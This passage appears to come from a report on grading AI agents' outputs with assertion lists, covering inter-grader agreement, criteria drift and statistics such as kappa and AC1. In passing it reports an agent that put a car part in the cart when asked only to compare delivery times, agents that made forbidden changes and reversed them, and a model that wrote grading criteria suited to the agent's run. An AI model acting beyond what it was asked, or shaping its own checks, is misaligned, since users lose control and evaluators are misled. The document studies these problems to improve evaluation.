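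A fixed list of assertions can't anticipate everything an agent might do. One agent, asked only to compare delivery times for a car part, also put the part in the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues search each run separately for such side effects. Graders who use assertions similarly need one open question, such as whether the agent changed anything the user had not asked it to change. They will agree on this question less often than on the specific items, but without it they would not record the unwanted part in the cart.

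### Equal totals from different items

Adding up assertions can hide disagreement about them. *From a Student's Question to the Half-Derivative* (2026) gives an example with two students, each of whom has seven scores between 0 and 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student A** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| **Student B** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

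Student A can calculate but can't explain one of the central ideas, while student B understands that idea but makes algebra mistakes. If the two students' scores were instead two graders' scores for the same solution, the graders would agree exactly on the total but on only two of the seven criteria.

Real graders show a similar pattern. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' written answers on individual criteria and gave overall scores. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine, yet the overall scores were reliable.

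Totals can be reliable because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a paper has 400 equally weighted pass/fail criteria, about the average in *PaperBench*, and two experts disagree on 20% of them. If each of the 80 disagreements is equally likely to favour either expert's total, their scores will typically differ by about √80/400, or 2.2 percentage points. The total is then good enough to rank agents, but if a developer uses one expert's judgements to decide what to fix, the other expert will disagree with a fifth of them.

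### Criteria that change during grading

Graders need criteria to judge outputs, but they often work out those criteria while grading. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in 2024. For example, a grader who has never seen an agent ignore a confirmed request is unlikely to have a rule about it.

Im's graders ran into such a case while settling their disagreements. Some customers confirmed a change and then ended the conversation before the agent had made it. The graders decided that the agent should still have made the change. They applied this rule to all seven runs of that kind, including any they had already settled, so the dataset had one standard for these cases.

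Rosset and colleagues had the opposite problem when a model wrote the criteria and graded the run in a single response. The model tended to write criteria that suited what the agent had done, so the researchers now have it write them before it sees the run. A team can apply both findings by developing its assertions on one set of outputs, where seeing examples helps, then fixing the wording and grading outputs that weren't used to write them. If a later case requires a change, the team should number the new version and regrade the earlier outputs it affects.

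### Agreement from a narrower question

The easiest way to raise agreement is to ask graders to judge less. After the first round of grading policy compliance, Im and the other grader met once and agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. They then relabelled all 120 runs. Raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but κ went from 0.32 to 0.31 because both graders now chose "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. AC1 rose from 0.32 to 0.60, so a report that gave only AC1 would have shown a large improvement.

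The revised question counts a run as compliant even if the agent made a forbidden change and then reversed it. This is reasonable if only the final state of the database matters, but it is the wrong question for finding out whether the agent tends to attempt forbidden changes.

Narrow scales can have the same effect on automatic judges. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation between judges of 0.94 to 0.98 with a rubric and 0.466 without one, but notes that two-level rubrics largely guaranteed the high figures for one group of questions. The questions without rubrics were also of a different kind, mostly free-form writing. When the researchers kept the questions and answers the same, the detailed criteria added nothing to reliability, as the correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer.

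Clearer wording can also increase agreement between automatic judges without increasing their agreement with human experts. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the criteria on which five automatic judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges (α) rose from 0.58 to about 0.65. Rewriting other criteria had almost no effect, so the gain came from choosing the disputed ones. Yet the judges' correlation with experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the medical conversations and dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting model had no access to the experts' ratings, so it could not tailor a disputed criterion to the reading they preferred.

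When people revise their own instructions, as *How2Everything* did for critical failures, they can at least check whether the new wording still covers what they meant. For the rectangle, the assertion "the solution states that x = y" would produce almost perfect agreement but remove grader B's objection from the data. To catch this, a team can ask experts for an overall verdict, with written reasons, on a sample of solutions before showing them the assertions. If the experts reject solutions that satisfy every assertion, their reasons will show what the list left out.
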